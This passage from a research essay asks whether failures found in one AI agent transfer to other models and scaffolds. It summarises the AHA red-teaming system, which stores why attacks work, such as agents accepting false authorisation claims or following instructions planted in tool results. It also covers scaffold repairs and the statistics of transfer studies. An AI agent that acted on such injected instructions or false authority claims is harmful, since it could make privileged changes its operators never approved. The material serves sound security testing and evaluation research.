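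With so few siblings, chance can also affect the label. Suppose an agent makes an error in 10% of runs when the trigger is present, and attempts each of three siblings three times. The chance that it avoids the error in all nine runs is 0.9⁹, or 39%, so ProbeAgent would often label a real habit as task-specific. The habit would meet the criterion for agent behaviour only 18% of the time. Huang and colleagues' results show some inconsistency of this kind. In four of the seven groups of similar failures that had more than one sibling test, the tests led to different labels.

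GPT-5.6-sol proposes the explanation, builds the siblings and judges whether the error recurs, so a misunderstanding in the explanation could affect the whole test.

Sibling tests measure whether an error recurs within one agent, which must be established before claiming that two agents share a habit. The next step would be to run one agent's siblings on other agents. Huang and colleagues left siblings out of their comparisons between agents, so it is unknown whether other agents share the 20 recurring errors.

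### Storing the reason an attack works

Mao and colleagues transferred explanations of attacks from one agent to another. Their system, Agent Hacks Agents (AHA), stores each weakness as a "vulnerability concept", which records why an attack works, the condition that enables it, an example, the resulting harm and an observation that would refute the explanation.

In one concept, the agent accepts a claim of ownership instead of checking who owns the credentials. The enabling condition is a privileged action that needs no independent authorisation. Seeing the agent verify ownership would count against this explanation. In AHA's tests, eight observations supported the concept and none refuted it.

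AHA ran a separate search for each of 18 combinations of model, coding scaffold and benchmark. The models were MiniMax M2.7, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the scaffolds were Claude Code and Codex. The tasks came from three benchmarks. AgentHazard spreads a harmful request over several user messages, AgentDyn plants instructions in tool results, and DTap does both in simulated workplaces such as a medical-records system.

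In each round, one sub-agent writes a hypothesis and states what would refute it. Only then does another write the attack. After the attack has run, a third compares the record with the hypothesis. An attack that succeeds for some other reason doesn't support the hypothesis. AHA keeps a concept only if it has at least three confirmations, at least one of them from a successful attack, and a score of at least 0.6 on this formula:

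score = (confirmations + 1) / (confirmations + refutations + 2)

Three confirmations and one refutation give a score of 0.67, which is enough for AHA to keep the concept. A second refutation lowers the score to 0.57, and AHA doesn't keep it.

Mao and colleagues sorted the 117 concepts from the searches into eight families. False claims of authorisation appeared in 15 of the 18 combinations, while fictional framing appeared in two. The unsuccessful hypotheses suggest that some of these attacks depend on a narrower condition. A false claim of authorisation usually had no effect by itself, but it worked when it gave the agent something to resolve before finishing, such as a blocked step.

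Mao and colleagues conclude that agents share a core of weaknesses. They measured the overlap between two searches as the number of families found by both divided by the number found by either, and it averaged 0.345. That isn't much above chance, since each search found three or four of the eight families on average, and random selections of that size would overlap by about 0.3. But the overlap was about 0.5 when the benchmark stayed the same and only the model or only the scaffold changed, so different agents do seem to have similar weaknesses on similar tasks.

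### Reusing explanations on other agents

To test reuse, Mao and colleagues froze the concepts and gave AHA new tasks. For each task, a model chose one concept and wrote one attack, with no second attempt. The table gives average success rates, some calculated from the published results. The last column gives the rates for attacks that the benchmarks' creators published for the same tasks.

| What changed | Concepts from elsewhere | Concepts found on the target | Published attacks |
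|---|---|---|---|
| Model (AgentHazard) | 67.8% | 77.4% | 65.2% |
| Scaffold, Claude Code to Codex | 37.7% | 43.9% | 32.4% |
| Scaffold, Codex to Claude Code | 40.8% | 50.0% | 41.5% |
| Benchmark, DTap to AgentHazard | 53.7% | 77.4% | 65.2% |
| Benchmark, AgentDyn to DTap | 42.2% | 47.6% | 48.6% |
| Benchmark, AgentHazard to DTap | 38.4% | 47.6% | 48.6% |
| Benchmark, DTap to AgentDyn | 7.7% | 25.0% | 10.7% |

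The concepts transferred better to new agents than to new kinds of task. On other models, they were 88% as successful as concepts found on those models. In the other scaffold, they succeeded 37.72% of the time on Codex and 40.84% on Claude Code, 6.21 and 9.17 points below the concepts found there. They did about as well as the published attacks or better when the model or scaffold changed, but worse every time the benchmark changed.

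The 7.7% result looks worse than it is, because AgentDyn is hard to attack even with concepts found on it. Mao and colleagues suggest that many DTap concepts depend on a system that stores records between steps, so they fit AgentDyn's tasks poorly. A missing condition would lower the success rate, but so would a wrong explanation or a badly written attack. Mao and colleagues report only success rates for these transfers, so the cause of a failed transfer is unclear, as it is for a failed replay.

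The averages also hide large differences between models. On AgentHazard, DeepSeek's concepts succeeded 86.67% of the time against MiniMax, compared with 75.56% for MiniMax's own. MiniMax's concepts succeeded only 43.33% of the time against Kimi, compared with 71.11% for Kimi's own and 62.22% for the published attacks.

DeepSeek was the easiest of the three models to attack in this test, yet its concepts transferred best. In Gray Swan's competition, however, attacks that had broken the most robust models transferred best. The results may differ because AHA writes a new attack for each task, so an attack can be strong even if its concept came from a weak model.

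### How much depends on the attacker's skill?

Each reuse involves a new attack, so the results also depend on the model that writes it. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the attacks in the Claude Code experiments, and GPT-5.5 wrote them in the Codex ones. Either model might often succeed without a concept, and Mao and colleagues had no comparison in which the same model attacked without one.

In the closest comparison, the same model worked on the same tasks with strategies, programs or example attacks saved from five other search methods. These methods averaged between 48% and 59% on AgentHazard in Claude Code, even though each had searched against the target model itself. AHA's concepts from other models averaged 67.8%, so they probably contributed something beyond the writer's skill. However, a weaker model, Qwen 3.7 Max, had generated the attacks in most of the other searches.

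When Mao and colleagues used Qwen for AHA too, AHA's success rate against DeepSeek in Claude Code fell from 85.6% to 70.0% on AgentHazard, from 37.5% to 33.9% on AgentDyn and from 59.2% to 53.1% on DTap. A tester with a weaker attacker could therefore underestimate how common a weakness is.

The comparison between scaffolds has a similar problem. Opus 4.8 discovered the Claude Code concepts and GPT-5.5 the Codex ones, so part of the gap between transferred and native concepts may come from the models that discovered them.

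AHA's ablations, which remove one part of the system at a time, are better evidence that the explanations matter. When AHA kept successful attacks without checking why they had worked, success on new tasks fell in all 18 combinations, by 13.4 points on average.

Another ablation removed the critic, a sub-agent that reviews the search every ten rounds. The critic looks for repeated templates, attacks that only fool the judge, neglected categories and vague hypotheses. Without it, success during the search hardly changed for MiniMax on AgentHazard in Claude Code, falling from 74.00% to 72.46%, but success on new tasks fell by 17.78 points, to 57.78%. So a search can keep breaking its source agent at almost the same rate while what it learns becomes less reusable.

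That was the largest effect among the 18 combinations. Removing the critic lowered success on new tasks by 5.8 points on average, but raised it slightly in three combinations.

### Do repairs transfer?

If the same repair stops a failure in several agents, the condition it removes probably contributed to the failure in all of them. Mao and colleagues patched the condition that enabled each family of attacks, then replayed the AgentHazard attacks with all the patches in place. The attack success rate, averaged over the two scaffolds, fell from 74% to 29% for MiniMax, from 66% to 31% for Kimi and from 88% to 45% for DeepSeek.

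This is good evidence that the patches work, but weaker evidence for the explanations. For example, one patch requires the operator's authorisation before any privileged change, so it would stop an unauthorised change whether the agent believed a false claim, misread the request or made a mistake.

*Adapting the Interface, Not the Model* (Xu, Wen and Li, 2026) tested whether repairs transfer across many more models. In its system, Life-Harness, GPT-5.5 read the failed runs of one small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on tasks such as shopping online, querying databases and serving airline customers, then edited the scaffold. The edits could clarify tool descriptions, add advice for similar tasks, correct or block actions before they ran, and intervene when the agent repeated itself or was running out of steps. Life-Harness kept an edit only if accuracy rose on the same batch of training tasks.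 After six rounds, Xu and colleagues froze the scaffold and tested it on new tasks.

They then used the repairs unchanged with 17 other open models in eight environments. Accuracy rose in 124 of the 136 combinations of model and environment, stayed the same in four and fell in eight, by at most 3.3 percentage points. Seven of the eight declines were in the newer Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 models, which already did well.

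Xu and colleagues also tested three frontier models in seven of the environments. The table shows average accuracy across those seven for selected models, calculated from the published scores. The last column shows the drop in failure rate, which makes it easier to compare models that started at different levels.

| Model | Without repairs | With repairs | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
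| Qwen3-4B-Instruct (source) | 31.5% | 64.5% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28.2% | 50.7% | 31% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 30.4% | 45.1% | 21% |
| xLAM-2-32B | 33.2% | 56.4% | 35% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.0% | 74.7% | 32% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 73.4% | 75.0% | 6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.0% | 78.8% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.0% | 81.4% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4% | 78.8% | 14% |

Repairs learned from a 4-billion-parameter model therefore helped models many times larger, including xLAM-2-32B, a model trained specifically to use tools. The repairs removed a smaller share of stronger models' failures, so they don't fix most of what makes a frontier model fail on these tasks.

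Several other studies have moved a scaffold tuned on one model to another. *MemoHarness* (2026) tuned a scaffold on GPT-5.3-Codex and found that it improved all six other models tested, by between 3.8 and 23.3 percentage points, though the paper cautions that this doesn't rule out model-specific quirks in the changes. *TTHE* (2026) reports gains on database questions of 24 points for MiMo V2.5 and 32 for GPT-5.5. But it had tuned the scaffold with DeepSeek on the same questions, so the gains may partly come from repairs that fit only those questions. *HarnessCompass* (2026) found that restricting edits to task-independent ones was crucial for improving results on new tasks.

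Repairs trained into a model may transfer less well. In *CoTrace* (2026), two trained versions of a model each solved at least ten more tasks than the original in the scaffold used for training. On a different benchmark and in a different scaffold, the original solved 18.7 of 89 tasks on average, one trained version solved 18.3, and the other solved about one more than the original. Both the tasks and the scaffold had changed, so it's unclear which removed the gain.

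### A shared weakness or a poor interface?

A repair that helps every model may have fixed a problem outside the models. Life-Harness improved database accuracy for all 21 models, including the three frontier ones. Some of its database repairs encode the checker's conventions, such as reporting 0 when a calculation returns an empty value or using a particular format for answers with several columns. A model can query the database correctly and still fail because nobody told it these rules.

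The shopping repairs also helped all 21 models. They include advice that a product about 5% over the stated budget can be acceptable. A model that rejects such a product is following the instructions, so its failure is little evidence of a weakness.

The results from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, are harder to attribute to the interface. The repairs raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 17% to 88% and Llama-3.3-70B's from 18% to 93%. The three frontier models scored between 94% and 97% without repairs, so the original interface was good enough for a capable agent. The weaker models seem to have had problems that the frontier models mostly lacked.

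Even so, the two weaker models may not have had the same problem. Life-Harness tracks where the agent has been in the simulated house, suggests its next action and, near the step limit, can put the object in the right place itself. These repairs could help a model that goes in circles, one that forgets what it has searched, or one that doesn't know when to finish. They also contain GPT-5.5's knowledge of how to do the tasks, which could help a weaker model whatever caused its failures.

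The frontier models solved 47–50% of the command-line tasks without the repairs and 49–53% with them. These models may share a weakness on such tasks that the small model's failures didn't reveal, or the unsolved tasks may be too hard or defective.

It would help to know which repair each model used and whether it prevented the original error. *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026) reports some of this. It tuned a scaffold only on a weaker Qwen model, raising that model's success rate from 29.2% to 78.0%, then gave the same scaffold to Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose success rate rose from 84.4% to 93.6%. Gemini used an added recipe for calculations in 94.2% of its runs, while the Qwen model used it in only 30.8%. A stronger model can therefore use a repair more than the model it was developed for, so the size of a gain is a poor measure of how much two models have in common.

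Success rates can also understate how well a repair transfers, because fixing one error may expose another. In retail tasks, Song and colleagues changed the environment and reduced GPT-4.1's mistakes in processing tool results from five to one, but its failures to follow the user's instructions rose from zero to three. If two agents share the first weakness but differ in the later one, the same repair could raise one agent's score and leave the other's unchanged.

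Song and colleagues also tested the cause more directly. Some agents had collected all the figures they needed but calculated the average incorrectly. When the researchers gave the model only the list of figures, it consistently got the average right, so they attributed the error to the other information in its context. Running the same pair of tests on other models would show whether extra information causes the same error in them or whether some of them can't do the calculation.

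## How can a study tell a shared weakness from a quirk?

A study can rule out the other explanations one at a time, starting with chance and defective tests, and then sort the remaining configurations by which agents fail on them. None of the agent studies described so far does all of this, although ProbeAgent comes close. An invented study of the wholesaler's agent, which is model A in scaffold 1, shows the steps. A search proposes 600 configurations, runs the agent once on each, and records 100 failures.

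### From 100 failures to 60

The tester first reruns each of the 100 configurations three times on the same agent, not counting the run that found it, and keeps those the agent fails at least twice. If 28 drop out, most of their original failures were probably chance, since an agent that fails an easy configuration 5% of the time will fail at least two of three reruns less than 1% of the time.

This filter also removes some real weaknesses. A weakness that causes failure in 90% of runs passes it 97% of the time, but one that causes failure in 30% of runs passes only 22% of the time. A tester who wants to catch occasional failures needs more reruns or a looser rule.

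Next, the tester runs checks like ProbeAgent's on the 72 remaining tests, including a review by someone other than the builder. If a model judges the answers, the tester should also submit the reference solution several times. Huang and colleagues did this 225 times across 72 such environments, and the verdict never varied. The judge was therefore consistent on correct solutions, but it could still be wrong about other answers.

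Suppose 12 of the 72 tests are impossible or reject correct answers. Their share rose from 12% of the original collection to 17% after the reruns, because defective tests like these fail every time. Removing them leaves 60 tests.

### Choosing the targets and the comparison group

The tester then runs the 60 configurations on models A, B and C, each in scaffolds 1, 2 and 3. If the tester changed the model and the scaffold together, a different result could come from either.

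Leaderboard data from Hardy and colleagues show why it is worth testing models in several scaffolds. They measured reliability on a scale where 1 means that a ranking reflects only lasting differences. Rankings of fixed model-scaffold pairings scored 0.935 to 0.994, but rankings of models, which are meant to hold across scaffolds, scored only 0.148 to 0.841. Because the data covered so few scaffolds, adding any number of tasks would have raised the model scores by at most about 0.10.

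A study should also run each pairing of model and scaffold on each configuration more than once. Hardy and colleagues had few repeats of the same task with the same model and scaffold, so they could not tell whether a result was a quirk of that combination or chance.

Time limits can also affect how many weaknesses scaffolds appear to share. In ProbeAgent's searches, Claude Sonnet 5 timed out in 46% of runs in one scaffold and in 12–13% of runs in each of three others. Of the six pairs of scaffolds, one shared two groups of failures, another shared one, and the other four shared none. When Huang and colleagues counted only completed runs, the first pair shared one group and the second shared none. Testers should therefore record timeouts separately from wrong answers.

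To estimate the base failure rate, the tester draws 60 configurations at random from the search's 600 proposals, applies the same validity checks, and runs them on the same pairings. The draw should ignore whether A passed. A sample of only configurations that A passed would probably be too easy for the other models as well, which would make the transfer of failures to them look too high.

The tester also sets aside a fourth model, D, until everything else is finished, because B and C may no longer be an independent check on the explanation by then. B and C played no part in the search, but their results may influence which failures the tester keeps and how the tester explains them.

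### The transfer matrix

The table shows how often each pairing fails the 60 selected configurations, using three new runs of each. The base rates are similar in all three scaffolds, so the table gives one per model.

| Model | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Scaffold 3 | Base failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% (source) | 58% | 57% | 15% |
| B | 64% | 52% | 53% | 30% |
| C | 56% | 40% | 39% | 10% |

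Normalised transfer is the increase in the target's failure rate divided by the increase in the source's, which is 75 percentage points here (90 − 15). In scaffold 2, normalised transfer is 0.57 for A (43/75), 0.29 for B (22/75) and 0.40 for C (30/75). B has a higher transfer rate than C but a lower normalised transfer, because B fails more often in general.

These averages don't show which configurations transferred, so the tester also sorts each of the 60 individually. A pairing counts as failing if at least two of its three runs fail. The next table gives the results, with the 12 defective tests in the last row.

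| Pattern | Configurations | Most likely reading | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails only on the source pairing | 12 | A quirk of this model in this scaffold | More reruns of the neighbouring pairings |
| Follows model A across scaffolds | 12 | A weakness of model A | Other models from the same company |
| Follows scaffold 1 across models | 12 | The scaffold hides something or imposes a limit | What the model saw, and the scaffold's settings |
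| Fails everywhere, with a passing reference solution | 24 | A shared weakness, a hard task or missing information | Repaired copies and sibling tests |
| Fails everywhere, without a passing reference solution | 12 | An impossible task or a faulty checker | Repair the test or discard it |

The same 24 configurations break both B and C in scaffold 2. B's normalised transfer is lower than C's only because B already fails 30% of the time and so has less room to get worse.

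Real results would be less tidy. Even if a configuration makes every pairing fail 90% of the time, the chance that all nine pairings fail at least two of three runs is only 77%, so the tester should allow an exception or two before deciding that a failure doesn't occur everywhere. The last row also needs some caution, because a missing solution doesn't prove that a task is impossible. The planner that Mehta and colleagues used often ran out of time before it could determine whether a task was solvable.

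The 24 configurations that break every pairing are the candidates for a shared weakness. Suppose 15 of them include a tool that silently cuts off its results. The tester can make a copy of each in which the tool's output includes the number of records left out. If the failure rates barely change, the tasks are probably hard for some other reason. If the failure rates drop close to the base rates, the truncation contributed to the failures. In that case, the agents are partly at fault if they could have asked for the missing records.

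Sibling tests then show how far the weakness extends. The tester puts the same kind of truncation into a mailbox search or a list of files and runs all the models on these new tasks. If B and C fail them far more often than they fail copies without truncation, they share a weakness that goes beyond one customer list.

Finally, the tester runs D once on each configuration in scaffold 2. D fails 24 of the 60 selected configurations (40%) and 12 of the 60 in the comparison group (20%). Of the 24 selected configurations that broke every other pairing, D fails 17 (71%). It fails only seven of the other 36 (19%), about the same rate as in the comparison group. So the failures that B and C shared with A were the ones that predicted how a new model would fail.

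### How many configurations are enough?

D's difference of 20 percentage points has a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 36 points. Even if A's rates were known exactly, D's normalised transfer could be from about 0.05 to 0.48. The study shows some transfer to D but gives only a rough estimate of how much.

A tester can work out the necessary size in advance. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give the standard formula for comparing two proportions, p₁ and p₂, whose average is p̄:

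n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of independent configurations in each group. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.842 sets 80% power, so four out of five studies would detect a real difference of the assumed size. For a transfer rate of 40% and a base rate of 20%, the formula gives 81.2, so each group needs 82 configurations. With 60 per group, the power is only about 67%.

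Smaller differences need far more. MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power*, a reference table from a research unit in Cambridge, gives 295 per group to tell 30% from 20%, 83 to tell 40% from 20%, and 40 to tell 50% from 20%. (It uses a slightly different approximation, hence 83 instead of 82.)

The search has to find more failures than the comparison needs, because some won't pass the checks. Hickey and colleagues adjust for patients who leave a trial by dividing the required number of patients by the share expected to remain. By the same calculation, if 60% of the failures found pass the checks, as in the invented study, the search should collect 82/0.6, or about 137.

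Losses can be worse in practice. Huang and colleagues scheduled 48 runs per pairing for their matched comparison of agents, six on each of eight tasks. Some tasks could not start in some scaffolds and others had few valid runs, so the comparison was left with 18 runs on five tasks. Kimi K3 failed four of its 18 runs, and with so few runs the 95% interval for its failure rate is 9% to 45%. A target with that result could have a failure rate well below a 20% base rate or more than twice as high.

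A matrix with many cells also produces false alarms. If the tester checks eight target pairings at the 5% level and nothing transfers, the chance of at least one apparently significant result is about a third, assuming the tests are independent. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a software library that can correct for this with Holm's method. With eight comparisons, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/8, the next below 0.05/7, and so on until one misses its threshold.

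### Why reruns can't replace new configurations

Running one configuration 82 times measures very precisely how often an agent fails it, but shows almost nothing about the other configurations, so it can't replace testing 82 different ones. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) deliberately uses a single task, with 52 runs per pairing. That design can show how much identical runs vary, but not how widely failures transfer.

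Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, separate the two sources of uncertainty. For n tasks with T runs each, the variance of an agent's average score is

σ_b² / n + σ_w² / (nT)

where σ_b² is the variance between tasks and σ_w² is the variance between runs of the same task. More runs reduce only the second term. With a budget of 400 runs, and tasks that differ five times as much as runs do, 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 runs each.

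The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of total variance due to differences between tasks. If ρ is 1, every rerun of a task gives the same result and adds no information, while if ρ is 0, a rerun is as informative as a new task. Mustahsan and colleagues measured values from 0.304 to 0.774 on GAIA, a benchmark of research and tool-use questions. Even at 0.304, the 100 tasks would give a standard error about 61% lower than the ten tasks.

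The number of independent results that the runs are worth is approximately

nT / (1 + (T − 1)ρ)

If D attempted each of the 60 configurations three times, the 180 runs would be equivalent to between 71 and 112 independent results over that range of ρ. Reruns help, but each one adds less than the last. At ρ = 0.5, even unlimited reruns of the 60 configurations would be equivalent to only 120 independent results.

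The denominator is called the design effect. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) ran each of its tasks 13 times, and the design effect ranged from 2.4 to 12.4. At 12.4, 13 runs of a task provide little more information than one run.

If ρ is 0.5, the same correction widens the interval for Kimi K3 from 9–45% to roughly 5–61%. Its 18 runs covered five tasks, with six runs on each of two tasks, four on a third and one on each of the other two. At that ρ, they carry about as much information as six independent results.

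Adaptive searches tend to collect variants of one failure, and these cause the same problem. Chandrahas's library handles this by resampling whole groups of related results instead of single runs. He notes that accounting for such groups can make standard errors more than three times as large as the usual ones.

Rerunning a benchmark is enough to detect a change in an agent's score on those particular tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) uses the variation between repeated runs to estimate that about nine runs per agent can detect a gain of two percentage points, and 36 can detect a gain of one point. A claim that a certain kind of failure transfers to other agents is about tasks nobody has run yet, so reruns alone can't establish it. The sample-size formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) accordingly gives the number of independent questions needed, with the number of answers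 per question as a separate input.

### Searching against several agents at once

A tester who mainly wants failures that transfer could search against several agents from the start and keep only configurations that break more than one. Researchers have tried a version of this with self-driving software. *SafeBench* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2022) generated 3,140 dangerous traffic situations in a simulator, such as a cyclist appearing from behind an obstacle. Some of its methods searched for situations that would make a stand-in driving program crash its car.

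They then ran every situation on four driving programs, each trained with a different learning method, and kept the 2,352 in which at least two programs crashed. They describe these situations as highly transferable.

The selection made the tests harder. The stand-in's crash rate rose from 49% to 79% with the least effective of the four generation methods, and from 73% to 81% with the most effective. But the stand-in was not an independent check, because it differed from one of the four selecting programs only in the random seed used for training.

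Xu and colleagues also scored the same four programs on the selected situations, where the programs crashed 75% of the time on average. This figure isn't a transfer rate, because every selected situation had already made at least two of the four crash. That requirement guaranteed an average of at least 50% in the runs used for selection.

A better estimate comes from seven other versions of the programs, which received extra information such as a camera image or a view from above. These versions were not used in the selection, and they crashed 67% of the time on average, so much of the difficulty carried over. They are only a partly independent test, though, because they used the same learning methods and trained in the same simulated town. The extra information may also have helped some of them drive better.

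For comparison, SafeBench also includes a harmless version of each type of dangerous situation, identical except that the other vehicles drive normally. One program's overall score was 0.83 on the harmless versions and 0.52 on the dangerous ones, which suggests that the other vehicles' behaviour caused much of the difficulty.

Selecting configurations that at least two agents fail can inflate the results. Suppose four agents each fail an independent random 20% of configurations, so they share no weakness. On 18% of configurations, at least two of them will still fail. The four agents' average failure rate on those configurations will be 54%, which looks like strong transfer. A fifth agent with the same base rate will fail only 20% of them.

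If the four agents failed by chance, fresh runs would show that the failure rate was inflated. If each agent always fails its own 20% of environments, the reruns will give 54% again, and only an agent not used in the selection can reveal the problem. With five agents, the tester can search against four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each agent has been left out once. Where possible, the agent left out should come from a different company than the others, since a closely related agent may share their quirks.

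Selecting configurations that cause failures broadly also raises the share of defective tests. In the invented study, defective tests caused 12 of the 100 original failures. If the tester had skipped the validity checks and kept only the configurations that broke every pairing, 12 of the remaining 36 would have been defective.

The method produces a set of configurations that break several agents. Such a set is more likely to challenge the next model, and the tester spends less time on failures that only one system has. But in the invented study, the method would have dropped the 36 configurations that broke only some pairings. Without them, the tester couldn't tell what share of A's failures are quirks, or discover that 12 came from scaffold 1 and might be easy to fix.

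A study of transfer should therefore run a separate search against each of several agents, with the same budget, and test the environments that make each agent fail on all the other agents. This measures transfer in both directions and keeps the failures that are specific to one agent. A joint search, run against several agents at once, is better for building a test set for future models, as long as nobody treats its failure rates on the agents used in the search as evidence that they share a weakness.
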